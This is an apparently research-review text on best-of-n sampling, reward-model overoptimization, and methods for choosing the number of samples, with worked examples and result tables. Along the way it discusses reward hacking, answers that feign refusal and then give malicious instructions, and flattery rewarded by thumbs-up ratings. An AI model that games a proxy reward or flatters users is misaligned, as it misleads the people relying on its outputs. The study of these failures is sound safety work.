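Average quality peaks at 3 samples and win rate at 31. At 10 samples, best-of-n wins nine comparisons in ten but is still worse on average than a single unselected answer. Making the dangerous answer a hundred times worse would not change the win rate, because a loss counts the same however bad the answer is. The error measures differ in the same way, with a misranking rate of only 0.2% but a mean squared error of at least 2.6, about 30 times the variance of quality among ordinary answers.

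Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, which show only which answer is better. Sriraman and Block argue that this leaves it unclear whether a true numerical quality exists, which is one reason they favor win rate. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on which answer best-of-n returns. Since best-of-n uses only the ranking, a measure of reliability for it should arguably depend only on the ranking.

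Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that winning comparisons is not always enough evidence of good behaviour. In their example, an answer that opens with a refusal but then gives malicious instructions may beat one that gives them outright, yet it is still unacceptable. They prefer average reward, particularly when a rubric defines what the scores mean.

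Sriraman and Block show the limits of their own measure by proving that the loss in average quality can be arbitrarily large even when the misranking rate and the coverage term are both close to zero. Conversely, if most answers have nearly the same quality, tiny errors in their scores can misrank almost a quarter of all pairs while the squared error is close to zero. Average quality then barely suffers, because it hardly matters which of those answers best-of-n returns.

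For right-or-wrong tasks, the choice of measure doesn't matter. If best-of-n succeeds with probability s and the reference model with probability s₀, the win rate is ½ + (s − s₀)/2, so whatever raises one measure raises the other. For open-ended answers, the choice depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. Win rate is a reasonable target for writing style, where a poor answer wastes a little of the reader's time, but a dangerous one for medical advice, where one bad answer can do more harm than many slightly better answers do good.

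### What the formulas require

To use the average-quality formula, a developer needs e and C for the given prompt. Comparison data alone are not enough to determine e. Estimating C requires knowing how often the reference model produces answers as good as the comparison model's. A coding team with reliable tests could measure that on a sample of problems, but few developers could do it for essays.

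The constants also matter. The main theorem leaves them unspecified, but a lemma in Huang and colleagues' appendix gives explicit values. With C = 5 and e = 0.01, the simplified formula gave 100 samples and a regret of 0.15. The explicit version is lowest at about 275 samples, where it guarantees only a regret below 0.31. For the opening example with f = 1%, the explicit bound under uniform coverage is lowest at 13 samples, which is almost exactly right, but it guarantees a success rate of only 7% there, when the actual rate is 83%.

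The win-rate inequality has no hidden constants and needs only m, which a developer can estimate from comparisons of ordinary outputs. But it guarantees a win rate above 50% only if m is below about 8%. The gold model in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment disagreed with 21% of held-out human votes. Some of that disagreement must be noise in the votes, so the true misranking rate could be lower, but we can't tell by how much from the votes alone. Very low rates are also hard to measure, because at m = 0.1% a test of 1,000 pairs would contain about one error.

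Ties cause a further problem on right-or-wrong tasks. If 20% of answers are right, 68% of pairs are either both right or both wrong, so they tie in true quality. A reward model with finely graded scores almost never gives ties, so each of these pairs counts as half a disagreement. Its m is then at least 34%, even if it scores every right answer above every wrong one. Best-of-n with such a model would pick a right answer whenever the samples included one, but the inequality would guarantee nothing.

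Other theory does not remove the need for these measurements. Hanneke and colleagues note that earlier analyses take the reward model's error as given, and they study when a selector can be learned from labelled answers. For right-or-wrong tasks, they give an exact condition for when this is possible with enough data, but the condition does not estimate the error of an existing reward model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* replaces the mean squared error with the largest error on any output. This gives a bound that stays finite as n grows, but to use it a developer would have to know the largest error even among outputs that nobody has seen.

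Experiments by Huang and colleagues show how much the safe number of samples can vary. They applied best-of-8,192 to answers from Mistral-7B, an open language model, on grade-school mathematics problems. Relative to a single answer, accuracy fell by 12% with the smallest of four reward models and rose by 64% with the largest. On one problem, using answers from a different model, the largest reward model scored every wrong answer below the highest-scoring right one, so more samples could only have helped. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt.

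## Selection rules that allow more samples without more pressure

Huang and colleagues point out that n in best-of-n controls both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model. Several newer rules control these with separate parameters, so a developer can draw 10,000 samples without relying any more heavily on the highest score.

### How the rules work

The simplest is top-quantile selection, which Sriraman and Block proposed:

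1. Draw n samples and rank them by proxy score.
2. Keep the best n/M of them, rounding up and breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of those at random.

With M = n this is best-of-n, and with M = 1 it returns a random sample. An output y appears n·q(y) times on average among the draws, and each copy is selected with probability at most M/n. Its final probability is therefore at most M·q(y), so the density ratio never exceeds M, however large n is. With many samples, the rule amounts to sampling from the top 1/M of the reference model's outputs, which has a KL divergence of log M. For M = 10 that is 2.3 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 26 samples and exceeds as n grows further.

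InferenceTimePessimism, from Huang and colleagues, favors answers in proportion to how far they score above a threshold:

weight = max(0, score − threshold) / β

1. Draw n samples and find the threshold at which their weights average 1.
2. Divide each weight by the weight of a perfect score. This gives the probability of accepting that sample.
3. Go through the samples in order and return the first one accepted. (If none is, the algorithm returns one extra draw from the reference model. In their experiments, the researchers fell back on best-of-n instead.)

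A smaller β raises the threshold and concentrates the choice on the top-scoring samples. These weights exactly maximize the average proxy score minus (β/2)·χ², so the rule applies the same kind of penalty at selection time that Laidlaw and colleagues used in training.

Soft best-of-n draws n samples and returns each with probability proportional to exp(τ·score). At τ = 0 the choice is random, and as τ grows it approaches best-of-n. With many samples, it approaches the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty of 1/τ. For scores between 0 and 1, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* proves that

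KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−τ)) )

With τ = 2, this limit is 1.9 nats at n = 100 and never passes 2 nats, whatever the number of samples.

### The same 100 samples under each rule

Suppose 100 samples have scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. Top-quantile selection with M = 10 is equally likely to return any of the ten best. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.021 has a threshold of 0.80, so it can return only the best twenty, with probabilities that rise in equal steps with the score. Soft best-of-n with τ = 10 can return any of the 100, and each is about 10% more likely than the one ranked just below it. With these settings, all three rules return the highest-scoring sample about 10% of the time.

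The table shows each rule's target probabilities. The last column uses different scores, with the top answer at 1 and the other 99 at 0. Best-of-10, applied to ten of the samples chosen at random, is included for comparison.

| Rule | Chance of the top answer | Chance of one of the top ten | Average score | Chance of the top answer if the rest score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |
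| Best-of-10 | 10% | 67% | 0.918 | 10% |
| Top-quantile | 10% | 100% | 0.955 | 10% |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 9.5% | 74% | 0.937 | 48% |
| Soft best-of-n | 9.5% | 63% | 0.905 | 99.6% |

If the reward model overrates a bad answer so much that it ranks it first, best-of-100 always returns that answer, while the three new rules usually avoid it. Among rules that give no sample more than a 10% chance of being chosen, top-quantile selection has the highest average score. This helps if the scores are mostly right, but if the ten highest-scoring answers are all bad, top-quantile selection always returns a bad answer, whereas soft best-of-n does so 63% of the time.

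The last column matters because a reward-model error might show up as an extreme score. Best-of-n and top-quantile selection use only the ranking, so the size of the gap doesn't affect them, but it does affect the other two rules. InferenceTimePessimism returns the top answer about five times as often as before, and soft best-of-n with τ = 10 becomes almost identical to best-of-100. A developer can prevent this by converting scores to ranks first, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* assumes scores of that kind.

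### Correcting the scores instead

Another approach keeps best-of-n but lowers the scores that look least trustworthy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on ordinary answers from the reference model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. Its prediction error is low on answers like those and high on unfamiliar ones. The method, called *caution*, subtracts λ times the squared prediction error from the proxy score and returns the answer with the highest result. This takes two more network passes per answer, which can run in parallel with the scoring.

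Caution doesn't limit the density ratio, which can still reach n. It relies on the reward model's worst errors being on unusual answers. A common mistake that the reward model scores highly would get little or no penalty, and an unusual but excellent answer could be penalized enough that it isn't selected.

Reward-model ensembles are an earlier version of the same idea. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five ratings, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Measured with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, neither method overoptimized with up to 12,500 samples. Final scores were up to about 30% better than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% better when a quarter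 of the training labels were wrong. A plain average of the five ratings still overoptimized with the noisy labels, because one model's inflated rating can raise the average.

In reinforcement learning, the two conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which considerably reduced performance. An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree, and five models trained on the same data may well share some errors.

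### Results on real tasks

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer for the weakest (1.4 billion parameters) and strongest (8 billion) of their four reward models.

| Model writing the answers | Weak reward model, pessimism | Weak reward model, best-of-n | Strong reward model, pessimism | Strong reward model, best-of-n |
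|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 | −3.1 | +4.8 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 | −4.4 | +29.7 | +30.5 |

With the weak reward model, InferenceTimePessimism turned best-of-n's loss into a small gain for every model. With the strong one, best-of-n did slightly better in three cases and clearly better with Mistral-7B, where InferenceTimePessimism was too cautious. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, a harder set of problems. With the weak reward model, InferenceTimePessimism gained 10% while best-of-n lost 20%. With the strong one, InferenceTimePessimism gained 91% and best-of-n gained 102%.

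These comparisons favor the new rule, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. When they also tuned n, the two methods performed about equally well. Sriraman and Block go further and say that tuned best-of-n mostly came out ahead, either in accuracy or by needing fewer samples. (Adam Block is an author of both papers, and of the one on caution.)

Huang and colleagues suspect that the choice of tasks explains the tie. All of these tasks have right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal in that setting. The new rule should have a larger advantage when quality varies by degree, such as when a grader judges a whole proof as well as its final answer. Their small test on 128 open-ended prompts was too noisy to show which method was better, so this prediction remains largely untested.

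Yu and colleagues tested caution on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by the same weak reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two problem sets were outside its training data. Each cell gives percent accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
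| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

At 512 samples, caution did much better than plain best-of-n on all three tasks. A fairer comparison is with best-of-n at its best n, which caution with 512 samples beat only on GSM8K. The method in the last column ignores the reward model's scores and returns the most typical-looking answer. It did almost as well as caution on GSM8K and better on the two unfamiliar tasks.

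Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer that lacked the required final line near the top of 1,000 samples, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A short, correct, properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Favoring the required format helps when a program checks the final line, but it might help less with essays.

The predictor's training target also mattered. On GSM8K, when the predictor learned to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 samples never rose above 74.9%. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but did slightly worse than a small one, apparently because it also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers too well.

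There is less evidence for soft best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts from a safety test and another language model judged true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, but it fell less with soft best-of-n. In the paper's theory, ordinary best-of-n is better when the proxy has no error, and soft best-of-n with a finite τ is better when it does.

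### Whether overoptimization ends

Huang and colleagues describe their rule as "scaling-monotonic", but they guarantee only that, for a fixed β, quality won't fall below a certain floor however large n becomes. More samples can still reduce quality if it starts out above that floor.

Top-quantile selection with M = 50 still overoptimizes in the opening example, where 20% of outputs are good and 1% are falsely top-rated. Up to 50 samples, the rule is the same as best-of-n, so success peaks at 83% with 14 samples and then drops to about 60% by 50. With thousands of samples, best-of-n success falls to zero, but top-quantile success settles at 50% because half of the top 2% of outputs are bad.

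A better M would have avoided the fall, and the best M depends on the reward model. The next table varies the share f of falsely top-rated outputs. The last two columns assume that the developer can draw unlimited samples.

| Falsely top-rated outputs (f) | Best-of-n at its best n | Top-quantile at its best M | Top-quantile at M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% (n = 5) | 67% (M = 3.3) | 0% |
| 1% | 83% (n = 14) | 95% (M = 4.8) | 90% |
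| 0.1% | 97% (n = 24) | 99.5% (M = 5.0) | 99% |

In every row here, it helps to separate the number of samples from how much the rule trusts their scores. Drawing many samples makes it nearly certain that there are good answers to choose from, and the rule doesn't have to pick the one with the most suspicious score. The example favors this approach, though, because the reward model ranks every good answer above every ordinary bad one. Real scores for good and bad answers overlap more, which may be another reason why tuned best-of-n performed comparably in the GSM8K experiments.

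In the last column, M = 10 is close to ideal for two of the reward models and useless for the third. The other methods also depend on a well-chosen parameter. In the theory behind InferenceTimePessimism, the recommended β is proportional to the root-mean-square proxy error, which developers rarely know. In the caution experiments, the best balance between score and penalty on GSM8K put most of the weight on the penalty, while on the harder tasks the penalty alone worked best. Soft best-of-n still has a parameter that trades proxy score against KL divergence, as Khalaf and colleagues note.

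Hsu and colleagues try to set the degree of caution automatically for each prompt. Their method estimates how many answers score close to the maximum and becomes more cautious when there are many, moving from exponential weights like those of soft best-of-n toward the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism. They report improvements over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. However, many answers may score highly because the prompt is easy and they are right, or because the reward model is wrong about them, and a developer can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone.

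Sriraman and Block accept that M needs tuning and expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when a developer doesn't need protection against large n. The case for a separate parameter is mainly practical. Huang and colleagues argue that a developer can make n as large as the computing budget allows and tune only β. If the budget later grows tenfold, the developer can keep the same β. With best-of-n, the developer would have to either accept more risk or leave the extra computing unused. In their experiments, InferenceTimePessimism also overoptimized less than best-of-n across a range of β values, although avoiding overoptimization completely usually took some tuning.

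A separate parameter can also be safer when a developer underestimates f. If the developer in the opening example tunes for f = 1% but the true figure is 10%, top-quantile selection with M = 4.8 would still succeed 52% of the time given plenty of samples, compared with 22% for best-of-14. But it can do worse when the developer is too cautious. Setting M to a quarter of its best value for f = 1% would give a success rate of only 24%, compared with 57% for best-of-4.

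## Choosing the number of samples from measured outcomes

Every rule so far has a setting that depends on how reliable the proxy is, which developers rarely know. They could instead measure true quality at several values of n and choose the n with the highest quality. The direct way is to run best-of-n at each value and judge all the answers it returns. Two newer methods estimate how true quality changes with n from a single set of judged outputs, sampled directly from the reference model.

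### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, needs outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, which might come from an answer key or from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use. The developer ranks the outputs for each prompt by proxy score and replaces each proxy score with a percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Percentiles are sufficient because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

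Let r(u) be the average true quality of outputs at percentile u. Best-of-n returns an output at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true quality is

V(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Treating n as a continuous number and setting the slope to zero gives the condition for a peak:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n·log u is positive for outputs above the percentile e^(−1/n), which become more likely when n rises slightly, and negative for outputs below it, which become less likely. At n = 5, this is the 82nd percentile. The condition holds when the outputs that gain probability are, on average, as good as the outputs that lose it. HedgeTune replaces the integral with a sum over the scored outputs, searches numerically for the n that makes the sum zero, and rounds that n to a whole number.

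A formula for r(u) makes it possible to do this by hand. Suppose

r(u) = u − c·u²⁰

The second term is small for most outputs (u²⁰ is only 0.12 at the 90th percentile) but reaches c at the very top, so c sets how badly the proxy overrates its highest-scoring outputs. Under best-of-n, the average of u^k is n/(n+k). Therefore

V(n) = n/(n+1) − c·n/(n+20)

and the slope is zero where

(n+20)/(n+1) = √(20c)

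| c | Quality of the highest-scoring output | Best n | Quality at n = 1 | Quality at best n | Quality at n = 100 | Quality at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | no peak | 0.50 | – | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With c = 0.8, true quality declines above the 86th percentile, and best-of-n does worse than a single draw once n reaches 36. With c = 0.2, exceeding the optimal n lowers quality very little. At c = 0.05 or below, quality never declines as the percentile rises, so V(n) has no peak and the equation has no solution.

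### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues support the search with a theorem. It applies to any selection method, including best-of-n, in which raising a single setting steadily shifts probability toward higher proxy scores. The theorem states that if true quality is bounded, average quality has at most one turning point as the setting increases. This leaves the four shapes listed in the first section. Steady improvement is one of them, so the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result.

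The theorem also needs a condition that its statement omits. Adding 0.8·u⁴⁰⁰ to the example with c = 0.8 represents a proxy that is accurate at the very top but wrong just below it. True quality is still bounded and never negative, as the theorem requires, but V(n) now has two turning points. It rises to 0.68 at n = 6, falls to 0.48 at n = 83, and climbs back to 0.79 at n = 1,000. The earlier proxy that added 5 points to a random 1% of answers produces the same pattern. The error in the proof is that it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

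Integration by parts gives the missing condition. The slope of the curve is

V′(n) = ∫ r′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of r(u), with positive weights that move toward higher percentiles as n grows, so V(n) can't change direction more often than r(u) does. If true quality rises with the percentile up to some point and then falls, V(n) changes direction at most once, and the theorem's conclusion holds.

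A developer can check for this by plotting true quality against percentile before trusting the search. Computing V(n) on both sides of the solution is also worthwhile, because the slope is zero at a minimum too. With the extra term, n = 83 satisfies the condition almost as well as n = 6, but it is the worst choice apart from n = 1.

### Best-of-Poisson and the experiments

Best-of-n can't be adjusted finely when n is small. Moving from one sample to two raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.19 nats, and a third sample raises it to 0.43. *Best-of-Poisson*, also from Khalaf and colleagues, allows intermediate values by making the number of samples random. For each prompt, the method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Since μ can be any positive number, the developer can set the average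 pressure as finely as they like.

When percentiles serve as the scores, the method also comes very close to the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty. For the same average percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. This result only concerns how efficiently the method raises the proxy score, so μ can overshoot the peak just as n can. HedgeTune has a matching condition for choosing μ.

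The researchers first tested HedgeTune on a curve with a known peak, r(u) proportional to u¹²·(1 − u). HedgeTune correctly found that V(n) is highest at n = √(12·13), or about 12.5. They then generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and took a reward model's ratings as the true scores. The proxy matched these ratings except among the highest-scoring summaries, where it reversed their order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, the true score rose and then fell as n increased. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

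A more realistic test reused the 12,600 outputs per prompt from Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiment, with a gold model's ratings as the true scores. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. Overoptimization was worse with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. Where quality peaked, tuning n or μ reached the peak. With some proxies, quality fell from the first extra sample, so n = 1 was best. With others, quality stayed flat or fell at first and improved only at large n. In later tests on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions, tuning also helped with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

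These experiments show that the best n varies between proxies and that choosing it well is worthwhile. They are weaker evidence that a developer could find the best n at low cost, because the realistic test used about 10 million true scores from the gold model for its 800 prompts. A developer who pays people to judge outputs may have a few thousand.

### One outcome per prompt

Many developers already have a different kind of record, from deployed chatbots that give one answer to each prompt. These records include the outcome of each answer, such as whether the code ran or the customer's problem was solved. Developers can generate more answers to the same prompts and compute their proxy scores, but they have no true scores for the extra answers. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates V(n) from such records.

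The method starts from best-of-n's density ratio, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹ for a recorded answer whose score is at percentile u among the answers to its prompt. At n = 8, the ratio is 8 for the highest-scoring answer, 3.8 for one at the 90th percentile, and 0.06 for one at the median. The developer needs only the answer's rank, which can be estimated from extra samples, so the method works without text probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

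Suppose the developer draws M extra answers and L of them score below the recorded one. Inserting L/M for u would give a slightly biased ratio. Schweisthal and colleagues instead use

ratio = n · C(L, n−1) / C(M, n−1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of n − 1 competitors that the recorded answer would beat. This is correct on average for any M of at least n − 1, and the same extra answers serve every candidate n. (A longer version handles repeated answers.)

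Multiplying each recorded outcome by its ratio and averaging over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of V(n). The estimate is noisy at large n because a few outcomes carry most of the weight.

### Correcting a wrong predictor

A model that predicts outcomes can reduce the noise. It might convert proxy scores into probabilities of success, for example. Applied to the answers that best-of-n would choose from the extra samples, it gives an estimate of V(n) with very little noise, but any error in the predictor goes straight into the result. The method, called BoN-DR, therefore adds a correction. For each prompt it computes

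average prediction for best-of-n's answer + ratio × (recorded outcome − its prediction)

and then averages over prompts.

Suppose the predictor gives best-of-8's answer to a prompt an 80% chance of being right. The recorded answer was at the 90th percentile, and the predictor gave it a 90% chance of being right, but it was wrong. This prompt contributes 0.8 + 3.8 × (0 − 0.9), or about −2.6. A success rate can't be negative, but such values balance out over many prompts.

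The correction cancels the predictor's errors, however large they are. If the predictor is too high by d(y) for each answer y, the prediction term is too high by the average of d over best-of-n's answers. The correction is too low by the average of ratio × d over the reference model's answers, which is the same number because the ratio converts one average into the other. A good predictor still helps, because it leaves smaller differences between predicted and measured outcomes for the ratios to magnify. Statisticians call such an estimate *doubly robust* because accurate predictions would also make up for wrong ratios.

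Schweisthal and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 24 possible answers. Sixteen common answers had success rates between 55% and 85%, and eight rare ones, which together made up 4% of outputs, had rates between 5% and 25%. The proxy added 0.65 to the scores of the rare answers, and the predictor overestimated their success rates by 0.4. Each of the 300 runs used 4,096 recorded outcomes. The figures below are on a scale where 1 means certain success.

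| n | Estimate | Average error | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Predictor alone | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Weighted outcomes alone | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | BoN-DR | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Predictor alone | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Weighted outcomes alone | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | BoN-DR | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

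The predictor alone gives a precise but wrong estimate. BoN-DR removes almost all of the error, but at n = 256 its interval covers nearly half of the scale. That interval is wider than the one from weighted outcomes alone because the predictor is least accurate on the answers that best-of-256 returns.

### Highest estimate or safest improvement

Schweisthal and colleagues offer two rules for choosing n from the estimates. *Value Maximization* picks the n with the highest estimated quality. *Safe Improvement* estimates how much each n improves on n = 1, computes a lower confidence bound for each improvement, and picks the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses n = 1.

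If the estimated improvement is 3 points at n = 4 (standard error 1) and 5 points at n = 64 (standard error 3), Value Maximization picks n = 64. If the lower bounds are 2.2 standard errors below the estimates, they are 0.8 at n = 4 and −1.6 at n = 64, so Safe Improvement picks n = 4.

The margin has to be larger than for a single comparison, because among many candidate values of n, one is likely to look good by luck. A bootstrap sets the margin by giving prompts random weights and recording the largest error across all values of n. With enough prompts, the chance that Safe Improvement picks an n worse than n = 1 is then at most about 5%. Both rules eventually find the best n as the number of prompts grows.

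In the simulation, n = 8 was the best candidate, with a success rate 7.1 points above a single answer's, while n = 256 lost 38.8 points. When the predictor overestimated the rare answers by 0.6, relying on it alone led to n = 256 and a large loss in every run. With BoN-DR, Value Maximization gained 6.9 points and Safe Improvement 6.7, and neither did harm in any run. When the predictor's error was 0.2, it was enough on its own to find n = 8. A biased estimate can still lead to the right n if the bias doesn't move the peak.

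### Results on school mathematics

The test on GSM8K used three models to write answers and two reward models, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) and Skywork (1.7 billion), to rank them. The researchers stored 512 answers to each question and knew which were correct. To imitate ordinary records, they revealed the correctness of one random answer to each of 3,973 questions and used the other answers only for ranking. They fitted the predictor on 3,500 further questions. The candidate sample counts were the powers of two up to 256, and the researchers measured how good each choice was on 1,319 unused questions.

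The researchers repeated this 100 times with different revealed answers. Each cell gives the average change in accuracy from n = 1, in percentage points. The harm rate, in brackets, is the share of repetitions in which the chosen n lowered accuracy. Value Maximization and Safe Improvement both use BoN-DR here.

| Reward model and answer writer | Always n = 256 | Predictor alone | Value Maximization | Safe Improvement |
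|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 (0%) | +4.8 (0%) | +4.5 (0%) | +4.0 (0%) |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 (100%) | +0.3 (0%) | −0.1 (53%) | −0.1 (12%) |
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 (100%) | −0.3 (100%) | −0.8 (73%) | −0.2 (14%) |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.7 (0%) | +23.7 (0%) | +22.9 (0%) | +20.6 (0%) |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.9 (0%) | +15.9 (0%) | +15.1 (0%) | +14.1 (0%) |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.1 (0%) | +3.1 (0%) | +2.9 (0%) | +2.2 (0%) |

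The hardest case is Qwen with OASST, where any selection did harm, so n = 1 was the best choice. Value Maximization still chose a larger n in most repetitions. Safe Improvement reduced the harm rate from 73% to 14%, which is still well above the nominal 5%. Because it is more conservative, it also produced smaller gains wherever the reward model was good.

The predictor alone had or tied for the highest average gain in five of the six cases, even though its 95% intervals never contained the true value from n = 4 on. Its errors were nearly the same at every n, so they hardly moved the peak, and it had almost no noise. The researchers had deliberately made it a strong competitor by fitting it to the same reward model's scores and the same kind of question. But a developer gets no warning when it fails, as it did on Qwen with OASST, where it selected a harmful n every time.

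Safe Improvement with weighted outcomes alone was even safer, with a 1% harm rate on Qwen with OASST. But its estimates were so noisy that it often stayed near n = 1 when more samples would have helped. On Qwen with Skywork, it gained only 0.4 of the 3.1 points available.

### Why large n is hard to evaluate

Recorded outcomes quickly become less useful as n grows, because best-of-n returns answers that ordinary records rarely contain. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted outcomes that would give the same precision. With ratios of n·uⁿ⁻¹, it equals the number of prompts times (2n−1)/n², or roughly 2/n. For the 3,973 questions, the effective sample size is about 930 at n = 8 and 31 at n = 256. On the GSM8K data, Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25 at n = 256 and 10 at n = 512.

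At n = 256, a single wrong answer ranked first can lower the estimate by up to 256/3,973, or 6.4 percentage points. The loss that mattered on Qwen with OASST was 1.5 points. The 95% interval there was 22.5 points wide, and narrowing it to 2 points would take about half a million prompts.

The intervals were also too narrow. At n = 256, BoN-DR's 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time on Qwen with OASST, and 75% of the time on Llama with Skywork. This is probably because many sets of records happen to contain none of the rare failures that carry the largest weights, which makes the estimate too favorable and its interval too narrow. This would explain why Safe Improvement did harm more often than it was supposed to. Adding n = 512 to the candidates raised the harm rate from 14% to 33% on Qwen and from 12% to 24% on Llama, both with OASST. A developer should therefore drop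 candidates with very small effective sample sizes before applying either rule.

Collecting fresh judgments is better when large n matters. If people judge the answers that best-of-256 returns for 1,000 prompts, every judgment has full weight, and a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Generating those answers takes 256,000 samples. BoN-DR needs at least 255 extra answers for each recorded prompt, or about a million in the GSM8K test, so it reduces the number of new judgments needed but not the amount of computing.

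### What the true scores measure

Both methods treat the measured outcome as true quality. Schweisthal and colleagues mention task success, human preference and click-through rates as possible outcomes, but developers should trust some of these much more than others. Thumbs-up ratings, for example, are easy to record but can reward flattery, as in the GPT-4o case. If the reward model shares that bias, the estimated curve will keep rising while the answers get worse. Still, choosing among nine values of n puts far less pressure on the ratings than training on them would.

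Preference records also work if people compared pairs of answers that the reference model wrote independently. The same ratios then give best-of-n's win rate against the reference model. A developer who cares about rare, very bad answers would still need numerical outcomes, because win rate doesn't measure how much worse one answer is than another.

It is usually better to spread a fixed number of judgments over many prompts. Four thousand judgments could cover 4,000 prompts with one answer each, or 40 prompts with 100 answers each. The second option would show in detail how true quality varies with the proxy score on those 40 prompts, but they might not be typical of the rest.

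### One n for every prompt

V(n) is an average over prompts, so the n that maximizes it can be wrong for most of them. Suppose the proxy is exact on half of a developer's prompts and follows the earlier example with c = 0.8 on the other half. The best single n is 9, which gives an average quality of 0.78. Using 5 samples on the unreliable half and 1,000 on the other would give 0.84, but the developer would have to know which half each prompt belongs to, and one outcome per prompt can't show that directly. The developer could estimate separate curves for broad categories, such as coding and medical questions, but each curve would be based on fewer outcomes. Schweisthal and colleagues leave learning a separate n for each prompt to future work.

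The chosen n also depends on the model that writes the answers. Khalaf and colleagues describe HedgeTune as a one-time calibration, but that holds only while the model, the reward model and the mix of prompts stay the same. On the same GSM8K questions with the same OASST reward model, 256 samples raised accuracy by 4.2 points for Gemma and lowered it by 1.5 points for Qwen. A developer who chose n = 256 for Gemma and kept it after switching to Qwen would get lower accuracy than with a single sample. Outcomes recorded before the switch can't correct this, because the ratios apply only to answers from the new model. The developer needs outcomes from that model, and until enough of them arrive, Safe Improvement's fallback to n = 1 is the cautious choice.

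## Repeated attempts against checkers that sometimes pass wrong answers

Many coding and mathematics systems use a checker that passes or fails each answer, for example by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with a key, rather than a score to maximize. The model tries again until an answer passes, and the developer sets the optimization pressure by limiting the number of attempts. If the checker fails a correct answer (a false negative), the model usually just needs another attempt. A false positive is more serious because the search ends with a wrong answer accepted. The *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of wrong answers that pass.

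### Why a late pass deserves less trust

Suppose half of a developer's problems are easy, with 20% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The checker passes every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones.

| First pass on attempt | Chance that it is correct | Chance that the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 12% |
| 10 | 64% | 48% |
| 30 | 34% | 99% |

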